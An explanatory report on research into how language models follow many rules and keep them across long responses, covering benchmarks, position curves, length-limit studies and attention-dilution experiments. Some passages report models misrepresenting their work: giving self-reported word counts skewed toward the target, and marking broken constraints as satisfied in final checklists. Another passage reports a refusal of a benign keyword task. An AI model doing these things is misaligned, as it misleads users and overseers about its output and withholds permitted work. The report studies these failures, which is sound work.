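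If anything, the calculation overstates the effect of compounding, because lapses may cluster in the same essays. Half the rules in the ten-rule prompt are also the five fixed rules, which are harder than the word rules, so starting from that prompt overstates how much each added word rule should reduce adherence.

Compounding can't fully explain Qwen 27B's results either, although they appear to match the prediction almost perfectly. Eliav also scored the five fixed rules by themselves and found the same collapse by 80 rules. Since this score always covered five rules, the models must have followed those five less reliably as the number of word rules grew.

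One possible reason is that following one rule can make another harder to follow. Each required word takes up space in an essay with a fixed length and number of paragraphs. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) studied prompts with up to ten instructions and identified growing tension and conflict between them as an important reason adherence fell.

But adherence can fall even when rules don't conflict. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used only one type of rule, replacing a given word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could handle 37 or 38 of these rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Because the rules are all of the same kind and don't affect one another, neither conflict nor a changing mix of rules can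 explain the decline.

Changing how the rules were presented did little to prevent the collapse in Eliav's experiment. The perfect-response rate fell to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules whether the prompt used markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message changed the share of rules followed by up to 8.7 percentage points at 160 rules. The move helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

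### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. They report the mean score across rules, which falls only if the model follows rules less reliably on average.

The 20 models' scores dropped in three different ways as the number of words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly all the words up to 150 or more, then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily. The weakest models dropped early and levelled off between 7% and 15%. GPT-4o included 94% of the words when there were ten, 49% when there were 100 and 15% when there were 500. The best score at 500 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 69%.

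At the highest counts, the task also becomes harder for reasons other than forgetting. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became noticeably less coherent. A longer report would have made the task easier, so part of o3's decline may come from its tendency to write short reports.

These limits were soon out of date. In May 2026, the software company Arize re-ran the test on newer models and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included essentially all 500 words, so the company extended the list to as many as 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, though it did worse at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half by 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half by 5,000. At the highest counts, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes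 refused the request because of the words on the list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output budget on reasoning and produced little or no report.

The improvement is large, but these are again mean rule scores. A model that followed each of 500 rules 99% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in less than 1% of its reports. The Arize results are therefore compatible with the collapse that Eliav found two months later.

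Keyword rules are also unusually easy to follow. They apply to the whole response, but the model can satisfy each one with a single word anywhere in the text, whereas it has to follow a rule like the dash ban in every sentence.

### Kinds of rule

GPT-5.5 looks much less capable when the rules are more varied. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of sentences or including a palindromic sentence. GPT-5.5 came first but kept only 80% of the rules overall, compared with 99% of thousands of keyword rules in the Arize test. With seven rules, fewer than half of its responses followed every rule. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

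The number of rules a model can follow therefore means little without a description of the rules. Some of Vasileva's rules were ordinary and others were very odd, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 would struggle with seven ordinary style rules. In Eliav's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 94% of its essays.

Models also kept a smaller share of the rules as Vasileva added more. Each extra rule reduced that share by about 8% of its previous value on average, but by only about 2% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the program-checked tasks of Xu and colleagues, the share stayed roughly level between one and three rules, but a decline as slow as Claude Opus 4.7's would be hard to see over such a short range.

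Compliance fell most for rules about structure when other rules were added. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only about 40% of the time when there were others. For sentence counts, the figure fell from 100% to about 54%. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell much less, from 98% to about 90%. Vasileva estimates that structural rules lose reliability about twice as fast as rules about words and letters.

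A rule that requires counting can be hard to follow even when it is the only rule given. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one rule at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas, but met a sentence-count rule only 73% of the time and a character-count rule 81% of the time.

Vasileva found that, within a given model, breaking one rule did little to predict whether a response would break another. The main exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature. A response with the wrong number of sentences, for example, tended to fail every rule that relied on that number. This is consistent with the finding by Elder and colleagues that conflict between rules matters, because Vasileva, unlike most people who write style guides, screened out incompatible combinations in advance, including about 98% of the twelve-rule sets.

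The order of the rules has a less consistent effect. In IFScale, models missed more of the words near the end of the list, and this bias was strongest with 150 to 200 rules. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used up to 20 rules, Claude and Gemini models did better on later rules, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to do better on earlier ones. Vasileva tested up to twelve rules and found that position had almost no effect.

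These results suggest that if more rules were added to the briefing, a model would start breaking the requirements for four headings and a word limit sooner than the ban on em dashes. This prediction is less certain for models that use dashes heavily, such as GPT-4.1 in Freeburg's essays. Vasileva's texts were also very short, with targets of 40 to 60 words, the length of two or three of the briefing's 60 sentences. A model that follows a ban alongside eleven other rules in a text that short could still break it later in a longer one.

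## Finding where in a long response adherence fails

Once the office has recorded where each lapse falls, it can plot adherence against position to see whether a model keeps a rule early in a text and breaks it later, which the total number of lapses would not show. The plot is easy to misread, because a model can miss a required item either by leaving it out of a section it wrote or by never writing the section.

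### Plotting adherence against position

The method is to cut every response into pieces, check the rule in each piece, and calculate the share of responses that keep it at each position. For the dash rule, six blocks of ten sentences will do. Suppose two models each write a briefing with six dashes:

| Sentences | Dashes, model A | Dashes, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 0 |
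| 21–30 | 1 | 0 |
| 31–40 | 1 | 1 |
| 41–50 | 1 | 2 |
| 51–60 | 1 | 3 |

Both models break the rules equally often in total, but model A does so at a steady rate throughout the response, while model B makes no errors in its first 30 sentences and then gets steadily worse. Repeating the instructions halfway through might help model B but would probably do little for model A.

Estimating the curve takes more than one briefing per model, and how many depends on how steep the decline is. If the chance that a sentence is clean drops from 0.999 in the first half to 0.981 in the second, ten briefings will contain about six lapses, nearly all in the second half. A drop from 0.992 to 0.988 has the same average, but the office would need more than 150 briefings to distinguish that drop from chance. The office should also collect some briefings written without the ban, because closing sections may contain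 more dashes than opening ones anyway. In that case, the curve would fall even if the ban worked equally well throughout.

Text a model never wrote should be counted separately from text that breaks a rule. Suppose a response must have four sections that each mention a cost. Model A writes all four but leaves the cost out of the last one, and model B stops after three sections that all mention a cost. Both models delivered 75% of the required mentions, but counting only the sections they wrote, model A followed the rule 75% of the time and model B 100%. Reporting both rates distinguishes model A's broken rule from model B's unfinished response.

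### Rules at set places in very long texts

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, report both rates for texts far longer than the briefing. Their tasks ask for a diary, a set of menus, a skyscraper floor by floor or a city block by block. The shorter version of each task calls for about 16,000 tokens and the longer one for about 32,000. Every prompt contains three kinds of rule:

- five single rules, such as a gym on floor 34
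- one range rule, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9
- one periodic rule, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th

The models date from late 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Length (tokens) | Sections written | Rules kept in written sections | Rules kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16,000 | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16,000 | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16,000 | 79.3% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
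| Llama 3.1 70B | 32,000 | 63.1% | 43.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 16,000 | 94.3% | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 32,000 | 66.2% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

GPT-4o followed the rules more often than GPT-4o mini in the sections it wrote, but it did worse overall because it left out about a third of the sections, sometimes giving only a few examples.

The position curves start to decline after about 4,000 tokens and keep falling towards 16,000. Wu and colleagues smoothed the curves with a moving average, so the exact point where the decline starts is uncertain. The briefing, at about 1,600 tokens, would end well before that point.

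In the table, all eleven models with results at both lengths, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, followed more of the rules in the sections they wrote when the task was longer. This appears to contradict those curves, probably because a model that stops early writes only the early sections, where it follows rules best. The overall rate fell for ten of the eleven models because they left more sections unwritten. The average over written sections can therefore rise even when a model delivers less of what the user asked for.

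Models did best on single rules, slightly worse on range rules and much worse on periodic ones. To follow a periodic rule, a model must remember it and work out which floors it covers, so counting errors partly explain these failures.

### Five runs of the same task

VOLTBench, the benchmark in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, goes up to 500 sections and about 100,000 words. Its tasks include stories, diaries, dialogues, Python functions and company profiles, in English and Chinese. Each model attempts every task five times. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B.

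If μ is the average length of the five runs and L is the target, the two main length metrics are:

Length variation = standard deviation of length / μ

Mean length accuracy = 100 · max(0, 1 − |μ − L| / L)

Either measure can mislead on its own. On a task with 100 sections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses varied in length by only 1.9%, but they averaged 176 words and two sections. Two runs of 10,000 and 30,000 words would score 100 for accuracy against a target of 20,000, because the score uses only the average length. VOLTBench also measures how much the number of sections varies. To assess quality, it runs programs to check structured output such as code, and uses a judge model for prose.

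Some tasks apply the benchmark's letter, keyword and theme rules to randomly chosen sections. In the longest of these, 100 of the 500 sections had a rule, and no model followed the rule in more than 40 of them. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* takes this as evidence that models can't carry out instructions deep in a long text. But the count doesn't distinguish sections that broke their rule from sections that were never written, and unwritten sections were very common. No model completed a task of more than 50 sections. With 100 sections to write, GPT-4o mini averaged seven and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. The result shows how little usable text the models delivered, but not how often they broke rules in the sections they wrote.

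Some responses stopped early, often with a closing remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others skipped sections, as when Qwen2.5 7B wrote chapters 1 to 10 and went straight to chapter 40. A script that numbers sections in order of appearance would record chapter 40 as the eleventh and check it against the wrong rule, so scripts that compute position curves should identify sections by their labels. Other responses degenerated into strings of near-synonyms.

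The researchers looked for signs of these failures in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. At every step, they averaged the attention to the words in the prompt that state the rules, across all layers and attention heads (the parallel units that compute these weights). In a 40-section diary task, this average peaked at the start of each new section. Qwen2.5 3B's peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens, and its text became repetitive. Qwen2.5 7B had an unusually large peak just before it skipped to the last section.

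The paper calls this evidence correlational. A model that no longer starts new sections has no section openings where attention could peak, so the missing peaks may result from the failure rather than cause it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change the attention or the prompt.

**The decoding remedy.** GLoBo, the paper's remedy, needs no retraining. It changes the scores from which software draws each token:

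1. Once a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a full stop or a line break and then raises the score of the next section's title.
2. If no break comes within a set margin, for example 100 tokens, it raises that score anyway.
3. Until the last section begins, it blocks the end-of-text token. It also blocks stock closing phrases.

With GLoBo, Qwen2.5 7B wrote an average of 15,651 words on the 100-section task, and its length varied by 14%. Without GLoBo, it wrote only 445 words. The paper's main reported gains of 148% more text and 69% less variation are relative to LongWriter-8B, a different model fine-tuned for long output, which averaged 6,320 words and varied by 45%. Mean length accuracy was 78% with GLoBo, 32% for LongWriter-8B and 2% for plain Qwen2.5 7B. GLoBo slowed generation by about 11%.

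The method also helped three other models, but the size of those gains is unclear because the paper gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without GLoBo as 1.7% in one table and 48.3% in another. GLoBo needs access to token scores, which many commercial services don't fully provide. It mainly keeps models from leaving sections unwritten. Its three steps don't ensure that a section contains its keyword, and a ban on dashes would require blocking the dash token separately.

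### Newer models on long outputs

Stopping early is much less of a problem for the best later models. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while GPT-4o averaged 1,241. Grok 4 is also newer than GPT-4o but averaged only 2,765. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) prompted models to write very long texts part by part, and GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, 11 times as many as GPT-4o mini's.

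Li and colleagues measured contradictions within stories instead of broken instructions. Their checker found about one contradiction per 90,000 words in GPT-5's stories and one per 19,000 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Shifts of tone, style or narrative perspective were much rarer. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the errors the researchers planted in test stories.

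The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length, as it would with a constant error rate per word. For six of the seven error types with published positions, the contradicting passage came on average between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. If each contradiction were between two random points, the later point would come about 67% of the way through on average. So either these models don't get worse towards the end, or the checker misses more of the late errors.

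However, avoiding contradictions is different from following style rules. GPT-5 could keep its plot consistent for 9,000 words and still start using dashes again after 3,000. The old position curves shouldn't be applied to current models, but these results don't show where in a response current models tend to break style rules.

### How far models miss a word limit

A length rule doesn't have a position curve, so the useful measurement is the size and direction of the miss. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words and defined the deviation as

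LD = (actual length − target) / target

For exact targets, the score is 100 · e^(5·LD) if the text is too short and 100 · e^(−2·LD) if it is too long. Texts that are too short lose more points because an editor can cut extra words more easily than supply missing ones. With a target of 1,200 words, a briefing of 1,100 would score 66 and one of 1,300 would score 85. Both are within the office's range, so a text with a middling score can be good enough for ordinary use.

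Most models still did badly, with 23 of the 26 scoring below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75.4 and missed by 13% on average. GPT-4o missed by 31% on average, which would be about 370 words on the briefing. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40. "At most" limits were much easier, and 19 models scored above 90 on them, but a model can satisfy such a limit just by writing very little.

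When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report their own word counts, the errors often made responses look closer to the target length than they were. Models that wrote too much for a short target underreported their word counts, and models that wrote too little for a long target overreported them. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written. Asking a model to confirm its word count therefore can't replace counting the words with a program.

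These results are from early 2025, but current models still miss word limits. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
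| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,701 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Eleven of the 20 exceeded the limit in more than half their briefs, and seven never exceeded it. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 5 wrote better briefs than Claude Sonnet 5 but exceeded the limit nearly every time. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which exceeded the limit in all 30 briefs at low, medium and high effort. The source documents were also long, and most LIFEBench models followed length targets less well with longer inputs.

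GPT-6 Astra clearly responded to the limit, because it averaged 7,084 words without one. With the limit, every brief was well below the maximum, at between 2,146 and 2,504 words. That margin is safe when there is only a maximum, but not when there is a range. A model that stayed the same proportion below 1,300 words would write a briefing of about 1,010 words and miss the minimum.

Models struggle to hit exact word counts even in one-line answers. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and Claude Opus 4.8, 49.5% of answers had the right number, and the average miss was 0.71 words. "Answer using exactly N words" worked far better than "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which only 28.9% of answers satisfied. A positive sentence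 with the number at the end also lowered compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7% in a comparison of nine models.

### Teaching a model to count its own words

A model might miss a length target because it has no internal record of how much it has written, or because it doesn't use the record it has. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on LIFEBench, tried to improve both the record and its use in four models with three to eight billion parameters.

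The first part of their method is reinforcement learning with a reward for length. For a response of length L and a target c, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

A 900-word response to a 1,200-word request scores 0.75, so the model is rewarded for getting closer to the requested length even when it misses. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

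The second part reuses the same responses as counting exercises. The researchers append a question asking how many words the text contains and train the model to give the correct number. A program counts the words, so even a response that badly missed its target provides a correct counting example. The counting loss has a small weight that shrinks to zero by the end of training.

| LIFEBench results for Qwen2.5 7B | Average miss | Score |
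|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | 53.8 |
| Instruction tuning on length examples | 60.1% | 30.1 |
| Length reward only | 17.2% | 70.9 |
| LARFT (reward and counting) | 10.8% | 80.6 |

The reward produced most of the gain. The counting exercises added to it, but on their own they barely changed how well the models met length targets. Instruction tuning made the misses larger, perhaps because it shows a model only good examples and never penalises a wrong length. LARFT had mixed effects on other instructions: on IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.9 to 81.4 and Qwen2.5 7B rose by about one point. The evaluation covered only targets below 4,000 words.

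The team then trained probes, simple regressions on a model's internal activations, to predict the final length of a response. A probe at the first generated token could predict this length from about the tenth layer of Qwen2.5 7B onwards, and a probe at the last token could recover it from as early as the second layer. Both results held before and after LARFT training, though the trained model's correlations were higher overall.

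Zhang and colleagues interpret the first-token result as planning, which other experiments test more directly. But the prompt states the target length, and the final length usually rises with it, so the probe may only be detecting the requested length. The last-token result also has a simple explanation, because the model has information about each token's position and token count closely tracks word count.

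A high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors. When targets range from tens to thousands of words, a probe can rank responses almost perfectly by length and still be off by 100 words on any one of them. Even after LARFT, an average miss of 10.8% would be about 130 words on a 1,200-word briefing, more than the 100 words the office allows either way.

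## Testing whether the instruction has lost its influence

Suppose a model avoids dashes in the first half of its briefings but uses them in the second. One possible cause is that the ban on dashes has less effect by then, because so much text separates it from the sentence the model is writing. The ban is still in the input, so the model can in principle use it at every step. The direct way to test how much it still affects the choice of the next token is to change the instruction, keep all the later text the same, and see whether the model's predictions differ. The idea that the instruction loses influence with distance, however, comes from measurements of attention.

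### Why a prompt's share of attention shrinks

Each time a model predicts a token, every attention head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Because the total is fixed, every new token takes some weight from the older ones. If a head spread its attention uniformly over a prompt of P tokens and t generated tokens, the prompt's share would be

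P / (P + t)

which is close to P/t once the response is much longer than the prompt. If the office's request takes 150 tokens, its share would be 50% after 150 tokens of the briefing, 16% halfway through and under 9% at the end.

Trained attention heads don't weight all tokens equally. A head can give one token a score high enough to outweigh thousands of others, so a rule could keep its full effect throughout a 1,600-token briefing. The formula describes what happens if training does nothing to counteract the dilution.

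### Drift in conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that this kind of dilution causes chatbots to stray from their system prompts. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the message it was about to answer with a preset question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. Code then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on and began to follow the other copy's.

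Li and colleagues measured attention in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. In the head they plotted, the system prompt's share of attention fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level within each reply. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, the share would instead decline smoothly with every new token, regardless of who wrote it. They showed only that attention and adherence fall together, and they call attention decay a hypothesis. The nearly level share within replies suggests that the briefing, which is a single reply, might lose little attention to the system prompt. But LLaMA2-7B can process only 4,096 tokens in total, so the replies in those conversations were probably much shorter than a briefing.

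Their remedy, split-softmax, makes the model attend more to the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is π, the method replaces it with π to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This improved adherence in LLaMA2-chat-70B but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it further. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked better in later rounds but took up context space. Neither result proves that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention could also help an instruction that had little influence from the first reply.

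*When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured attention to the words of a rule within single responses. Of the 14 models tested, 13 did worse on IFEval when they reasoned before answering. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning usually lowered attention to the rule during the answer, and the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made adherence worse. If the amount of text after the rule were what mattered, longer reasoning should have gone with worse adherence, but it didn't. These models are also old, and newer ones, such as Qwen3.5 27B in the ComplexIF tests, followed rules much better with reasoning than without.

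### The same text after two prompts

If two prompts lead a model to write different texts, later differences inside the model may come from those texts rather than from the prompts. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, removed this ambiguity by placing the same human-written passage after both prompts. The title refers to the theorem that a black hole retains almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

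The method has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in a known way. In one pair, the only difference is whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. Other pairs are paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences.
2. Put the same passage of Wikipedia text after each prompt.
3. At each distance t from the prompt, subtract one run's hidden state from the other's. The hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at a token in a given layer, and the last layer's list determines the next-token probabilities.
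4. Average over several passages and fit a curve to the size of the difference.

The difference shrank roughly as a power of distance:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

Pure dilution would give α = 1. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At those rates, the difference at the 1,600th token is between 14% and 22% of what it was at the 100th, whereas pure dilution would leave 6%. The difference between two unrelated sentences started larger than the difference from a one-word change, but shrank at about the same rate.

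Training made the prompt's influence fade faster; untrained networks had exponents of only 0.2 to 0.5. Xiang traced this to two paths by which information about the prompt reaches a token. The token can attend to the prompt directly, or to an intermediate token whose hidden state already contains that information. In an untrained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, in every layer after the first, the indirect path carried most of the difference late in the text, and it barely faded. Within roughly the first billion tokens of training, that path began to lose information about the prompt.

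This analysis also showed that the attention weight on the prompt was a poor guide to how fast the prompt's influence faded in the fully trained Pythia model. Attention heads put much of their weight on a few tokens, such as the first, that carry no information about what distinguishes one prompt from another. The attention plots in the two earlier papers could be misleading for the same reason.

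**The theorem.** Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference in the final layer. For a model with L layers and a prompt of P tokens,

difference ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t or P. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that the hidden states don't come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Since t eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, the limit goes to zero. For any given text, the prompt's effect on the next token must therefore vanish if the text is long enough.

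The theorem's limit becomes informative only for responses far longer than any real one. It requires t to be much larger than P · e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at a step. In the early layers of the trained Pythia model, the median gap was 17 to 18, so e^Δ is over ten million. With a 150-token prompt, t would have to exceed a billion tokens, and the deeper layers would require even more. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured exponents, and it gives no reason to expect a lapse in sentence 55.

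To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang cancelled the dilution with an attention boost. The boost adds s · ln((q + 1)/P) to the score of each prompt token except the first, where s is the strength, q is the current position and P is the prompt's length. At full strength (s = 1), this multiplies the token's weight, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, by the ratio of the total length to the prompt's length. For the 150-token request, that ratio is nearly 12 by the end of the briefing. As a placebo, Xiang boosted an equally long stretch at the start of the Wikipedia passage by the same amount.

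| Strength | α, prompt boosted | α, placebo | Rise in perplexity, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | | |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.63 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.53 | 16.1% | 10.3% |

The figures are for layer 11 of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. A version of the boost tuned separately for each attention head stopped the fading altogether but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks, which seems right for the quantity measured.

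That quantity doesn't directly measure adherence to a rule. The prompts in these pairs were mostly ordinary sentences, and a remark about the weather in Paris doesn't help a model predict an unrelated encyclopedia article. A preliminary run with passages the model had written from the prompt gave similar exponents, but those prompts weren't rules either. A ban on dashes also affects only a few token choices, so it could work well even if its average effect on the hidden state were tiny.

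### How a prompt acts through the text

A prompt also influences later tokens through the words it has already led the model to write. If the prompt is in French, the first sentence will probably be too, and after a few French sentences a model would continue in French even if someone deleted the prompt. The test holds the text fixed to remove this indirect influence.

Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to guess, from a short stretch of the output, which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for the small Pythia model, where chance was 50%. It couldn't distinguish prompts that differed by a one-word detail, a paraphrase or genre. The test used only three scenes.

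Language persists because every sentence is written in it, which leads the model to write the next sentence in it too. A detail like rain or snow appears once, if at all, and later sentences don't have to repeat it. When the text was held fixed, the trace of the language in the hidden state faded about as fast as that of a one-word change, so the model doesn't preserve language better internally. Language can also be lost by chance. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts from Qwen switched language partway through, mostly to Chinese.

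The briefing's rules probably differ in the same way. Every sentence already written shows the plain tone, so the model can maintain it by continuing the text, much as it can with French. The 1,300-word limit isn't visible in the text, so the model has to get it from the request. The dash ban is in between. Thirty sentences without a dash suggest a style that avoids them, but a single dash weakens the pattern.

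The boost had its largest effect on an actual instruction in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. With a system prompt to answer only in French, 31% of its 2,048-token samples were entirely in French without the boost, compared with 94% with the boost at half strength. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

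The side effects were serious. In the larger model, the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, later replies talked about the instruction about as often as usual. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to 84% or 91%, depending on the strength, but with only 32 conversations per setting, the increase could be due to chance.

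A constant boost, which doesn't grow with the length of the text, worked about as well. The benefit therefore came from more attention to the instruction in general. The French result doesn't show that the instruction's influence weakened over the 2,048 tokens, because it may have been too weak from the start.

Most important, Xiang tested only small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The power-law measurements come only from models without instruction tuning. We don't know whether an instruction fades at the same rate in a model that an office would use.

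### Rescoring the same poem

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured the prompt's effect on token probabilities, which is closer to what a user sees. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model under a different prompt and recorded the probability of every token again. Some of the new prompts reworded the request for a poem, and others asked the model to rate one.

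A switch from writing to rating changed the probabilities more than a rewording did, by 0.034 per token on average against 0.010 in the first experiment. The effect of the switch faded as the poem went on. The researchers fitted the curve

y = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

where x is the token's position. On this curve, the effect falls by half between the 10th token and the 100th, from about 0.041 to 0.020. The last term is the level at which the effect would settle in a longer text. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.0165, so the data are compatible with an effect that disappears and with one that has nearly finished falling by the 100th token.

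The team repeated the test on four more models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Llama, EuroLLM-9B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the effect of the switch fell towards that of a rewording. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it also fell at first but stayed clearly larger than the effect of a rewording to the end. Both of those models are instruction-tuned, but so is Mistral-7B-Instruct. The gemma and Qwen results are some evidence that an instruction's influence can level off above zero. However, 100 tokens is only about four sentences of the briefing, and Marklová and colleagues didn't test rules.

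### Restating a rule and breaking it

A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation may still be able to quote it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built a benchmark called DriftBench to measure how often this happens. Each of its 38 tasks asks for a research proposal that meets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and avoids a few banned moves. Seven models worked on every task in four ways:

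- a single request
- six turns in which the user mostly just writes "Continue."
- six turns in which the user pushes for changes, such as more novelty or one more component
- the same six turns with pauses after the second and fourth, when the model has to go over the original task again

After each of the first five turns, the model was asked, in a separate copy of the conversation, to reproduce the objective, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the question couldn't serve as a reminder. A judge model scored the final proposal from 0 to 4, where any score below 4 means the proposal stretched or violated at least one constraint.

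The "knows but violates" rate is the share of conversations under pressure in which the final proposal scored below 4 even though the last restatement was at least 80% accurate. The models could nearly always restate the rules, and the only restatements below 80% accuracy were ones that an output limit had cut short.

| Model | Rate, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
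| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges differ so much because most proposals scored 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off. Under the Opus judge, about 91% of the "violations" were proposals that had only stretched a constraint. Human raters found outright violations in 2 of 26 proposals from single requests and 15 of 41 written under pressure. So the pressure did lead to more outright violations, but the rates in the table overstate how often a model clearly broke a rule.

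The rates also include errors that were there from the start. In one task on measles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, but its first proposal and every later one set the limit at 1,000. It restated the correct figure after the fifth turn, yet its final checklist marked the rule as satisfied. This counts as "knows but violates", although the model had not drifted. The final checklists of five of the models included 229 rules that the models had broken. They marked 223 of these as kept and none as broken.

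The timing of the failures suggests that the amount of text wasn't their main cause. When Kruthof had the Opus judge rescore each turn for two of the models, Flash-Lite's failures under pressure rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed. Neither model showed a sudden drop when the user's message was "Continue." The push for novelty seems to have caused most of the failures, which suggests that they came from a conflict between the original rules and the latest request.

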